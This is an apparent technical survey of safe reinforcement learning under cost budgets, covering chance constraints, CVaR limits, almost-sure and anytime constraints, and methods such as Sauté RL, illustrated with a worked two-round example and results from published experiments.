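| | Ignores the first round's cost | Remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| Never randomises | 4 | 5 |
| May randomise | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Memory helps because the risk of an action depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated. Randomisation helps because a deterministic agent can reach only certain failure probabilities. After a costly first round, it can either always play "fast" again, for a failure probability of 25%, or never do so, for a probability of 0. Since 25% exceeds the limit, it must never play "fast" again, which leaves all of the allowed risk unused.

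Memory also makes the problem easier to solve. If the agent ignores the first round's cost and plays "fast" with probabilities f₁ and f₂, it goes over budget with probability f₁f₂/4. The pairs (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) both meet the 10% limit, but their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), goes over budget in 12.25% of runs. The feasible policies therefore do not form a convex set, and a search that improves a policy step by step can get stuck. Including the cost so far in the state makes the state space larger, but the probability of going over budget is then linear in the occupancy measure, so the linear program from the previous section works again.

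In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) build a class of policies around this kind of randomisation. In each state, the agent tosses a biased coin to choose between two candidate actions, and both the bias and the candidates depend on the state. The best policy in the example belongs to this class. After a costly first round, the agent chooses between "fast" and "slow" using a coin with a bias of 0.4, and it doesn't need a coin in the other situations.

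Cordiano and colleagues claim that their algorithm converges to a feasible and optimal deterministic policy. The example suggests that this cannot hold in general, because the best deterministic policy earns 5 and the optimum is 5.4. Their proof assumes that the risk converges as the multiplier λ approaches its final value. In the example, the deterministic agent's risk jumps from 25% to 0 as λ passes its final value of 4. The claim may be more likely to hold when the agent observes continuous random quantities, since it can use these in place of a coin flip.

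Jumps of this kind also occur in more realistic problems. Ono and colleagues simulated a Mars landing on real terrain, with four million possible landing points at each stage, and tried to shorten the rover's drive to its scientific targets. When they allowed a 1% risk of failure, the best plan was to aim for a site near target D, with a risk of 0.990% and an expected drive of 637.81 metres. When they allowed 0.1%, the plan switched to a safer site near target E, with a risk of 0.016% and a drive of 644.82 metres. The method found no intermediate plan that used the full 0.1% allowance.

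Choosing at random, with about 9% of missions going to D and the rest to E, would raise the overall risk to 0.1% but shorten the expected drive by only about 0.6 metres. The missions sent to D would still face a risk of almost 1%. A chance constraint averages over the agent's own random choices as well as over the weather. This seems reasonable for a fleet of delivery vans, but less so for an agency that lands one spacecraft.

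The constraint averages over situations too. With a limit of 10%, a situation that arises in fewer than 10% of runs may have no protection, because the limit can hold even if every such run fails. Suppose the first "fast" were costly in 10% of runs instead of half. The agent could then always play "fast" again after a costly round. It would go over budget in half of those runs, but in only 5% of all runs. According to *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), the main computational obstacle is that the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. Their algorithm instead gives each history its own condition, chosen so that the overall limit holds. It handled a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes, and its solutions were typically within a few percent of the optimum.

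A chance constraint also ignores how far a run exceeds the budget, so totals of 2 and 200 count as the same failure if both are over it.

### Estimating the risk from samples

So far the transition probabilities have been known. If an agent has to learn them, it needs enough data to find a good policy and to be confident that the policy is safe. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi study how much data this takes when the constraint limits the probability that the total discounted cost exceeds a budget.

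The method tracks the remaining budget b. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that a run goes over budget if it is in state s at step t with b left. If the policy chooses action a there, then

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − γᵗc(s, a), t + 1),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise, and the calculation works backwards from there. In the two-round example there is no discounting and the cost is random, but the same steps apply. After a free first round, q is 0. After a costly one, the agent plays "fast" with probability 0.4 and goes over budget half of those times, so q is 0.2. The average of the two is the 10% found earlier.

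A computer can only store a finite table, so Lu and Yi cut the run off once the remaining discounted cost is negligible. They also round the budget down and the costs up. These changes never make a policy look safer than it is, so any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the original constraint. However, a safe policy may fail the test if its total cost often ends just below the budget.

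The learner then draws the same number of sample transitions for every combination of state and action, and estimates a range of plausible transition probabilities for each. At every step of the backward calculation, it uses the values in that range that give the highest risk. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the risk of every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. This matters because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so testing each one on its own data would be impractical.

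Lu and Yi prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is of the order of

|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. The first term is what it takes to learn a good policy in an ordinary MDP. The second is the cost of certifying that the policy is safe, and it quadruples when the margin halves. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

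The result means that a chance constraint need not greatly increase the amount of data needed for learning, but it depends on strong assumptions. Each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, and the learner can sample any state and action at will, which is realistic for a simulator but not for a robot. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, and it holds relative to the best policy that passes the rounded test by the margin ρ, rather than the true optimum. Most importantly, the bound covers data but not computing time. Lu and Yi assume that the learner has a planner that solves the constrained problem, although they also show that exact planning is NP-hard even when the transitions are known.

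One test of the method used a standard model of a power grid with 14 nodes and a battery at one of them. The agent charges and discharges the battery to earn money, but the total discounted overload on the power lines may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. There were only 145 candidate policies, so the planner could check them all.

For comparison, Lu and Yi used a limit on expected cost that guarantees the same safety. Keeping the average cost at or below 0.045 ensures that at most 15% of runs have a cost above 0.30, because if more did, the average would be above 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 (Markov's inequality). With known transitions, the best candidate under the chance constraint has a return of 4.46376, while the best mixture of candidates under the expected-cost limit has a return of 4.45525, about 0.2% lower.

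The experiment ran 60 trials for each sample size. With up to 1,000 samples per combination of state and action, the learner could not certify any policy. With 1,500, it returned a policy in 59 of the 60 trials, and with 5,000, or 4.4 million samples in total, it found the best candidate every time. The expected-cost method, which also had a statistical safety margin, returned nothing until it had 20,000 samples per combination.

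The small gap in return seems specific to this grid and its candidate policies. In a synthetic test with eight decisions between a safe and a risky action, the learner's return was 4.39954 under the chance constraint and 3.90793 under the expected-cost limit, a difference of about 13%. Randomisation also mattered in that test. The best deterministic policy had a return of 4.40376, and a numerical search found a randomised policy with a return of 4.50970. In the two-round example, where the probability of exceeding a budget of 1 is limited to 10%, the expected-cost limit would hold the average cost to 0.1 and reduce the best value from 5.4 to 2.4.

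Lu and Yi also describe a method that learns randomised policies directly from runs, without a model of the transitions. They used 168 million runs to learn policies for the synthetic task, then tested one policy on 602,267 new runs. Its estimated risk was 12.6%, or 12.8% with a margin for error, so it met the 13% limit. Its return of 4.29506 was below that of the best deterministic policy, and the theory does not guarantee that the method gets close to the optimum. Still, a test on new runs is useful however a policy was trained. Confirming that failures are rare takes many runs, though. An engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs.

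### Variance and bias in training

Training a neural network with gradient methods is also difficult, because the safety of a whole run is a single yes or no that may depend on hundreds of actions. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a gradient estimated from whole runs is correct on average but varies widely from sample to sample. Training is therefore slow and sometimes fails. Counting the safe steps gives a steadier signal but leads training towards the solution of the more conservative problem based on Boole's inequality.

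One compromise is to reward the agent for stretches of consecutive safe steps. With a stretch of one step, this is the same as counting steps, and with a stretch as long as the run, it is the exact joint constraint. For any length in between, a policy provably satisfies the joint constraint if the expected number of stretches containing a violation is at most δ. The compromise isn't always less strict than counting steps, because with stretches of six steps, a single unsafe step in the middle of a run puts a violation in six overlapping stretches.

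Chen and Paternain compared the three versions on six simulated tasks with runs of about 200 steps, aiming for 95% of runs to be safe. The table gives the return, with the share of safe runs in brackets:

| Task | Single steps | Six-step stretches | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, straight course | 374 (60%) | 380 (87%) | 3 (61%) |
| Car, straight course | 241 (56%) | 230 (88%) | 71 (87%) |
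| Ball, circle | 103 (63%) | 143 (84%) | 18 (81%) |
| Car, circle | 55 (75%) | 64 (82%) | 27 (96%) |
| Ball, reaching goals | 0.9 (66%) | 1.5 (80%) | −0.7 (76%) |
| Car, reaching goals | 1.2 (89%) | 1.7 (88%) | 0.0 (97%) |

The six-step version had a much higher return than the whole-run version on every task, and was usually safer than counting single steps. Only the whole-run version reached the 95% target, on two of the car tasks, and there it lost most of the return. In theory, the other two versions are at least as strict as the joint constraint, so a policy that satisfied either of them would have been safe in 95% of runs. They must therefore have missed the target because training did not find policies that satisfied their constraints.

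## How can the cost of the worst runs be limited?

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on the average cost of the worst runs takes account of how far they go over budget. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Suppose 95% of runs have zero cost and the other 5% each have a cost of 2. The worst tenth of runs then have an average cost of 1. If that 5% each have a cost of 200 instead, the average rises to 100, so a limit on CVaR can allow the first case and rule out the second.

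### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let C be the total cost of a run, and let α be the fraction of runs that count as the worst. The value at risk (VaR) is the cost that separates these runs from the rest:

VaR = the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α.

A limit on the VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, because the VaR is at most B exactly when no more than a fraction α of runs have a cost above B.

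The CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. In the two-round example, take α = 1/2. If the agent always plays "fast", a quarter of the runs cost 2 and half cost 1. The worst half consists of all the runs that cost 2 and an equal number that cost 1, so the CVaR is 1.5. Averaging the runs whose cost is at least the VaR, a common shortcut, is correct only for continuous distributions. Here the VaR is 1, and the three quarters of runs that cost at least that much average only 1.33.

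A smaller α makes the constraint stricter. For the always-fast agent, the CVaR is 1 at α = 1, where it equals the ordinary average cost. It rises to 1.5 for the worst half of runs (α = 0.5) and to 2 for the worst quarter (α = 0.25), which is the cost of the worst possible run. Many papers state the confidence level 1 − α instead, so a CVaR "at 95%" usually refers to the worst 5% of runs.

Three policies in the example tie under a limit of 0.75 on the expected total cost, but their CVaRs differ:

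| When the agent plays "fast" again | Value | Average cost | CVaR of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the first round cost 0 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| On a fair coin flip | 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Only if the first round cost 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Always | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

The CVaR is never lower than the VaR, so limiting the CVaR to B also ensures that at most a fraction α of runs cost more than B. The two measures can still rank policies differently. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, compare a guaranteed cost of 0.5 with an even chance of 0 or 2. When α is 0.5, the guaranteed cost has a VaR and a CVaR of 0.5, while the gamble has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 2, so someone who minimises the VaR would take the gamble.

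A CVaR limit is still a limit on an average. If the limit allows the worst 1% of runs to cost 10 on average, one run in 1,000 can cost 100, as long as the others cost nothing.

### A threshold in place of a ranking

The definition of CVaR seems to require ranking all the runs, and the ranking changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to avoid this, which computes the VaR and optimises the CVaR at the same time. It uses the formula

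CVaR = min over s of { s + E[(C − s)⁺] / α },

where (C − s)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold s, or 0 if it doesn't. Raising s by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > s)/α times as much. This is worthwhile as long as more than a fraction α of runs cost more than s, so the minimum is at the VaR. For the always-fast agent, thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 give 2, 1.5 and 2, and the lowest of these is the CVaR.

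A policy therefore meets a CVaR limit of B if there is some threshold s for which

E[(C − s)⁺] ≤ α(B − s).

Once s is fixed, this is a limit on an expected cost, where the only cost is the excess over s at the end of the run.

Suppose the CVaR of the worst half of runs may be at most 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the average excess can be at most ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Only runs with a total cost of 2 exceed this threshold, each by 1, so they can make up at most 10% of runs. The best policy is then the same as under the 10% chance constraint, with a value of 5.4. No other threshold gives a higher value. For example, a threshold of 0 limits the average cost to 0.6, for a value of 4.4, and a threshold of 1.2 rules out any total of 2, for a value of 5.

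The two constraints give the same limit here only because no run can exceed the threshold by more than 1. If two costly rounds brought the total to 11 instead of 2, the chance constraint would still allow this in 10% of runs, but the CVaR limit would allow it in only 1%.

### Remembering the threshold

The agent does better if it knows how much of the threshold is left, as with a chance constraint on the total cost, so Bäuerle and Ott add this amount to the state. After a cost of c, the remaining threshold s becomes (s − c)/γ. Dividing by the discount factor γ converts it to the scale of the next step's costs. The agent is penalized only at the end of the run, for any amount by which the remaining threshold has fallen below zero. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs no other information about the past. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, although the state includes a continuous quantity.

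The designer still has to find the best starting threshold, and testing each candidate means solving a whole MDP. The result is not always a convex function of the threshold, so a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a threshold that is not the best one.

Bäuerle and Ott tested the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units of money and plays five games, winning each with probability 80%. Staking everything each time maximises the average final amount, but leaves the gambler with either 160 units or nothing. Never betting maximises the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The best policy for roughly the worst half of outcomes averaged 12.31 units in that half over 100,000 simulated runs, compared with zero for staking everything.

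Penalizing the excess only at the end of a run makes learning difficult, because the agent gets no feedback about risk until then. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) reformulate the problem so that the agent receives a reward at every step. They prove that their algorithms converge and bound the error from storing the additional state on a grid.

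### Mixing policies can raise the CVaR

Bäuerle and Ott minimise the CVaR, for which a deterministic policy is enough. This result does not carry over to problems in which the CVaR is a constraint, although *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) cites it for them. In the example, with a CVaR limit of 1.2, the best deterministic policy earns 5 and the best randomised one earns 5.4.

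Randomising between two policies can also raise the CVaR above the average of their CVaRs, a drawback it does not have under the earlier constraints. An agent that always plays "slow" has a CVaR of 0, and the cautious agent, which plays "fast" again only after a free round, has a CVaR of 1. If a coin flip before each run decides between these two policies, 37.5% of runs cost 1. These runs make up three quarters of the worst half, so the CVaR is 0.75, while the average of the two CVaRs is 0.5.

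The usual proof that there is no duality gap assumes that the midpoint between two policies has the average of their costs. CVaR need not satisfy this, so the proof does not apply. In the example, the best value under a CVaR limit of 0.5 is 3, but the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is 3.5, at a multiplier of 3. There is no gap when the limit is 1.2.

### Training with sampled runs

For larger problems, Chow and colleagues train a randomised policy with gradient methods. They minimise one expected cost while limiting the CVaR of another, but the same method works for maximising reward. In each iteration, the algorithm generates a batch of runs with the current policy and updates three quantities:

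1. The threshold rises if more than a fraction α of the runs reach it, and falls if fewer do.
2. The policy changes to improve the objective, with a penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above the threshold.
3. The multiplier λ rises if the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and falls if it is below.

The threshold changes fastest and the multiplier slowest, so the threshold settles near the current VaR before the policy changes noticeably, and the multiplier responds to a policy that has almost settled. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under certain conditions, including that some policy stays strictly within the limit. Because of the duality gap, one could hardly expect much more than a local guarantee.

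The penalty depends only on the runs above the threshold. If those are the worst 5%, the agent can learn to reduce the risk from only about five runs in a batch of 100. Because gradients estimated from whole runs vary widely, Chow and colleagues also give versions that learn after every step and include the remaining threshold in the state.

### A limit at the start or at every step

A CVaR limit set at the start of a run may not hold later in the run. In the example with a limit of 1.2, the agent plays "fast" with probability 0.4 after a costly first round. Of the runs that reach this point, 20% end with a total cost of 2 and the rest with 1, so the worst half average 1.4, which is above the limit. If the designer imposes the limit again after the first round, the agent can play "fast" only with probability 0.2, and the value falls from 5.4 to 5.2.

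As with the expected total, a new limit that counts only the remaining costs is too permissive. One round never costs more than 1, so the agent would always play "fast" again, which would give a CVaR of 1.5.

A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal when the agent reconsiders it later. CVaR with a fixed α is not time-consistent. Bäuerle and Ott point out that the original plan does remain optimal if the agent instead fixes the initial threshold and reduces it as costs arrive. In the example, the agent starts with a threshold of 1 and receives a penalty of 4 for each unit of cost above it. After a round that incurs a cost, the threshold is 0. "Fast" then has an expected penalty of 2, equal to its additional reward, so playing it with probability 0.4 is still optimal.

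Another way to get consistency is to change the risk measure. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) calculates the risk of a run from the risk of each step, working backwards, so that ordinary dynamic programming applies. With CVaR at each step, this nested measure counts only the worst half of the possible next situations, then only the worst half of what can follow each of those, and so on. In the example, a limit of 1.2 on the nested measure also gives a value of 5.2.

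The nested measure can be far more cautious over longer runs. Ten rounds of "fast" cost 5 on average, and the worst half of the runs cost about 6.2 on average. The nested measure is 10, a total that occurs in only one run in 1,024. That caution may suit a designer who wants protection in every situation, but the measure no longer describes the worst half of the runs.

CVaR can also apply to individual steps rather than totals. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a robot's speed over all its steps. This controls the fastest steps, but a run can still accumulate a high total from many moderate steps.

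### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Distributional methods train a neural network to predict the full range of possible future costs instead of only their average. An early method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), assumes the costs follow a bell curve, which gives a simple formula for the CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail when extreme costs are relatively common or when the distribution has several peaks.

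*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids the assumption by training a network to predict the quantiles of the future cost for each state and action. The algorithm averages the highest quantiles to estimate the CVaR, then penalizes the policy in proportion to this estimate. It raises or lowers the penalty multiplier according to the CVaR of recent complete episodes, so errors in the network do not affect that adjustment.

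The error in the CVaR is at most the root mean square error in the quantiles divided by √α. For the worst 1% of runs (α = 0.01), the CVaR error can therefore be up to ten times the quantile error.

Keswani and colleagues compared the method with five others on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. It had the lowest cost on seven tasks, and its costs on the tasks that limit a robot's speed were 19% to 63% lower than those of leading alternatives. With a four-legged robot, the results were as follows:

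| Method | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| WCSAC | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| Lagrangian training (soft actor-critic) | 1,707 | 13.7 |
| PID Lagrangian training (TD3) | 2,948 | 40.5 |

The method also changes how the agent learns about rewards, so the improvement is not due to the CVaR penalty alone. The costs in this comparison are averages rather than CVaRs.

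The penalty in each state is also based on the remaining cost, not the run's total. In round two of the example, "fast" has a CVaR of 1 whether or not the first round incurred a cost, so the agent can't learn from this penalty to be careful only after a costly round. The multiplier does depend on whole episodes, but changing it can only make the agent more or less cautious everywhere.

### A decomposition that underestimates the risk

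Tracking the remaining threshold requires a state variable that can take a wide range of values. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and others proposed tracking the risk level instead, meaning the fraction of future runs that count as the worst. This number is always between 0 and 1, so it is easier to store on a grid. Several later algorithms adopted the idea, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that tracking the risk level can give the wrong answer, however fine the grid is.

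Their counterexample has a single decision. They state it in rewards, but subtracting each reward from 100 turns it into costs. A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the cost is always 90. In B, the agent can choose a safe action that costs 100, or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. The aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst half of the runs, which is the CVaR at the 50% level.

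With the safe action, the worst half of runs are those that start in B, so the CVaR is 100. With the gamble, 20% of all runs cost 150, and runs from A that cost 90 make up the rest of the worst half. The CVaR is then (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114, so the safe action is better.

The decomposition instead considers every possible share of the worst half that could come from B. For each share, it averages the worst runs from the two states in that proportion:

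| Share of the worst half from B | Safe action | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 60% | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

For a fixed action, the CVaR is the highest value over all possible shares, which correctly gives 100 and 114. The decomposition picks the better action separately for each share and then takes the highest value, which is 96. In effect, the agent chooses its action after learning which runs will count as the worst. With a CVaR limit of 97, the problem would appear to have a solution, although no policy has a CVaR below 100.

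The error can also lead to a bad choice of action. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, which also uses rewards, the decomposition predicts a CVaR of 100 but selects actions that yield 0, when another action would have yielded 50. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. A similar decomposition works for VaR, even for choosing a policy. Methods that track the accumulated cost, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, don't have this problem.

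In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to risk levels that cannot be consistent along a run. They prove that the reported value is never worse than the true CVaR of the resulting policy. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, so a policy that violates a safety constraint can appear to meet it.

They also show that a single policy based on the risk level cannot always work for every starting risk level. In their example, agents that care about the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of runs all reach the same state with a risk level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. Their analysis covers deterministic policies.

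### Limits on variance

A limit on the variance of the total cost discourages unpredictable runs, but it also penalises unusually low costs. In the two-round example, playing "fast" once and "slow" once has a variance of 0.25. The cautious policy has a variance of 0.19, because fewer of its runs have zero cost. A variance limit of 0.2 would therefore allow the cautious policy and rule out the other, which has a lower average cost and also never costs more than 1. If the agent could incur extra cost on purpose, it could even satisfy the limit by adding cost to its low-cost runs. Variance also lacks time consistency, as Bäuerle and Ott note. Its main advantage is that every run helps to estimate it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that estimates based on CVaR or on counting violations break down when violations are rare, while its own estimates remain stable. They rely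 on Cantelli's inequality, by which the probability of a cost at least t above the mean is at most v/(v + t²), where v is the variance. The bound can be loose. For the cautious policy, it gives an upper limit of 10.7% on the probability of a total cost of 2, which never occurs.

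## Can a policy be kept within budget on every run?

Limits on the average cost, the probability of overspending or the cost of the worst runs can all leave some runs over budget. In a finite model, an almost-sure constraint requires every run that the policy can produce, however unlikely, to finish within budget. The cautious policy from the two-round example, which repeats "fast" only after a first round with no cost, meets this requirement and earns 5.

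An anytime constraint applies the same requirement to the running total at every step, which matters when the agent can go over budget and then recover. Suppose the example has a third round in which the agent always refuels, with a cost of −1 and no reward. If the agent plays "fast" in both earlier rounds, it finishes with a total of at most 1, so it satisfies the almost-sure constraint and earns 6. But in a quarter of runs its running total reaches 2 before it refuels, which breaks the anytime constraint. The best policy under the anytime constraint still earns 5.

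A budget can also build up gradually during a run. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies an agent whose total resource use after t rounds may never exceed ct, where c is a fixed allowance per round. An agent that uses too much early on can break this limit even if it finishes within the total allowance.

McMahan and Zhu solve both kinds of problem with one method, which lets the designer set a separate limit on the running total at each step. To limit only the final total, the designer makes the earlier limits too loose to matter. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" differently, to describe a training algorithm that meets a limit on expected cost at every iteration, with a chosen level of confidence. Because that limit applies to the expected cost, individual runs can still go over budget.

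### Adding the cost so far to the state

To stay within budget in every run, the agent has to know how much it has already spent. McMahan and Zhu therefore add the running total to the state and build a new decision process in four steps:

1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. For each state and total, keep only the actions whose every possible cost leaves the total within budget.
3. Add each combination of next state and new total that these actions can produce, and repeat until the last step.
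4. Solve the resulting MDP, which no longer has a constraint.

Let V(s, c, t) be the most that the agent can still earn if it is in state s at step t and has spent c. Then

V(s, c, t) = max { r(s, a) + E[V(s′, c + cost, t + 1)] },

where the maximum covers only the actions that passed the check. After the last step V is 0, and if no action passes the check, V is −∞. In the two-round example, the calculation works backwards through three situations:

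| Situation | Actions that pass the check | Most the agent can still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Round two, total 1 | Slow | 1 |
| Round two, total 0 | Slow, fast | 3 |
| Round one, total 0 | Slow, fast | 5 |

In round one, "fast" is worth 3 plus the average of 3 and 1, or 5, while "slow" is worth 1 + 3 = 4.

An agent that ignores the first round's cost can earn only 4. If it sometimes plays "fast" in both rounds, some of its runs cost 2, so it has to give up "fast" in one of the rounds to stay within budget on every run.

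McMahan and Zhu prove that this method finds the best policy, even among policies that use the entire history. Because the new process is an ordinary MDP, any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve it. However, it can be very large, since the number of different totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

### Dead ends

The check in step 2 covers only the next step, so an action can pass it and still lead to a dead end, where every available action might exceed the budget. Suppose the two-round example ends with a compulsory drive home that costs 1, and the budget is still 1. "Fast" passes the check in the first round because the total cannot exceed 1 in that round. But if the round costs 1, the drive home takes the total to 2. An agent that played "fast" whenever it passed the check would reach this dead end in three quarters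 of its runs.

Backward induction, which starts from the last step, removes such actions. With a total of 1 before the drive home, no action passes the check, so the value there is −∞. Any action that might lead there also has a value of −∞, because an average that gives −∞ any weight is −∞. This rules out "fast" in both rounds, so the agent plays "slow" twice for a value of 2. If the value at the start of the run is −∞, no policy satisfies the constraint.

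McMahan and Zhu show that dead ends cannot occur if every state has an action that never incurs a cost, as "slow" does in the original example. A designer can sometimes provide such an action, for instance by letting a warehouse robot stop, but a plane in flight has no equivalent action.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Before the agent learns to earn reward, the method estimates whether each remaining budget is enough to finish the run safely and removes actions that would leave too little.

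Even where dead ends are impossible, an agent that relies on a one-step check can lose reward. The simplest method simulated in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* runs an ordinary budgeting algorithm and skips a round whenever the next action might break the limit. It can lose more reward to skipped rounds than a method that accounts for the limit from the start, because it doesn't save budget for actions that use a lot of it.

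### Memory, randomness and sudden jumps

The loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large. In McMahan and Zhu's example, the first step uses up the whole budget with probability one half, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can earn a reward of x at a cost equal to the whole budget. If it remembers the first cost, it can take the reward in the half of runs where the budget is untouched, for a value of x/2. Without that memory, it must always refuse because it might exceed the budget, so it earns nothing however large x is.

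Randomisation, by contrast, never helps. Any randomised policy that satisfies the constraint can be made deterministic by replacing each random choice with the best of the actions it sometimes takes. Every run of the new policy could also have come from the old one, so it stays within budget. The value is at least as high, because the best action is at least as good as the average one.

This differs from a chance constraint, which lets the agent make a risky action acceptable by taking it less often. In the two-round example, with a limit of δ on the probability of overspending, the best value is 5 + 4δ for any δ up to 25%. The agent gains the extra 4δ by occasionally gambling after a costly first round. When δ is zero, it can never take that gamble, so it has no reason to randomise.

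An agent that replans partway through a run using the budget it has left will also reach the same decisions. This is because the calculation already finds the best choice for every state and total, and staying under budget in other runs can't make up for exceeding it in this one. Gan and Mandal therefore consider anytime constraints close to their own, which apply after every possible history.

However, the best value can change abruptly when a cost or the budget changes slightly. If the budget in the example falls from 1 to 0.99, "fast" can never pass the check, and the best value drops from 5 to 2. Under a limit on the expected total cost, the same change lowers the best value only from 6 to 5.96. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value is a continuous function of the rewards but not of the costs or the budget. They conclude that standard methods such as linear programming do not work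 for the original problem.

Whether an outcome is possible matters more than its exact probability. If "fast" had a one-in-a-million chance of costing 2, the agent could never use it. A designer therefore needs to know the highest cost each action can have, and testing cannot prove that a higher cost is impossible.

### Sauté RL

When the possible costs are unknown, an agent can learn from penalties instead of following a list of permitted actions. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state that a neural network observes. Once the budget runs out, they replace each step's reward with a fixed penalty. These changes affect only the environment, so any standard algorithm can train the agent.

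Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite and the best policy avoids it, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. They show that the best value approaches the infinite-penalty value as the penalty grows, but for any given finite penalty, exceeding the budget can still be worthwhile if it happens rarely enough.

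Suppose that in the two-round example, the agent receives −n instead of its usual reward for a round in which it overspends. After a costly first round, choosing "fast" again earns (3 − n)/2 on average and "slow" earns 1, so the agent chooses "slow" only if n is above 1. If "fast" were costly 1% of the time instead of half the time, n would have to be above 197.

Very large penalties also cause problems. In a task of balancing a double pendulum, raising the penalty to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly runs, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary cost of a step in that task is between 0 and 1.

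The fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to limit further costs once it has exceeded the budget. If costs are never negative, the agent cannot get back within budget, so it receives the same penalty at every later step whatever it does.

The experiments used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and small robots that drive to a goal. On one pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues combined the method with three training algorithms and tested five policies for each, with 100 runs per policy. No run went over budget, whereas ordinary Lagrangian training and CPO both produced policies that sometimes did.

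On the double pendulum, the policies from Lagrangian training and CPO favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the limit only on average. On the same task, when the state didn't include the remaining budget, the agent left part of the budget unused and performed much worse. Including it made little difference on the simpler pendulum, where every run started from nearly the same position and so used the budget at about the same rate.

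The following results, from runs collected during training, are for a robot that must reach a goal with a budget of 20:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Cost exceeded by 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.89 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 58.0 |
| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 55.1 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.9 | 33.0 |
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 |

The Sauté agent earned about 6% less than the Lagrangian one. According to Sootla and colleagues, most of its runs had similar returns, but in a few the robot put safety ahead of reaching the goal.

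Some runs still went over budget. On a similar task with a simulated car, at least 99% of runs had zero cost, but the average cost across all runs was 0.22. The remaining runs must therefore have had an average cost of at least 22, which is above the budget of about 20.

Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on budgets chosen at random between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than a policy trained only on a budget of 60. The method doesn't prevent the policy from exceeding its budget during training, so Wachi and colleagues list it as safe only after training has converged.

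### Penalties in proportion to the cost

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they make the penalty depend on the size of the total. The agent receives no penalty for a run within budget, and a penalty of λ times the total cost for a run that goes over. It receives the penalty for all the cost so far when it crosses the limit, and for any further cost as it arises, so it still has a reason to avoid further cost.

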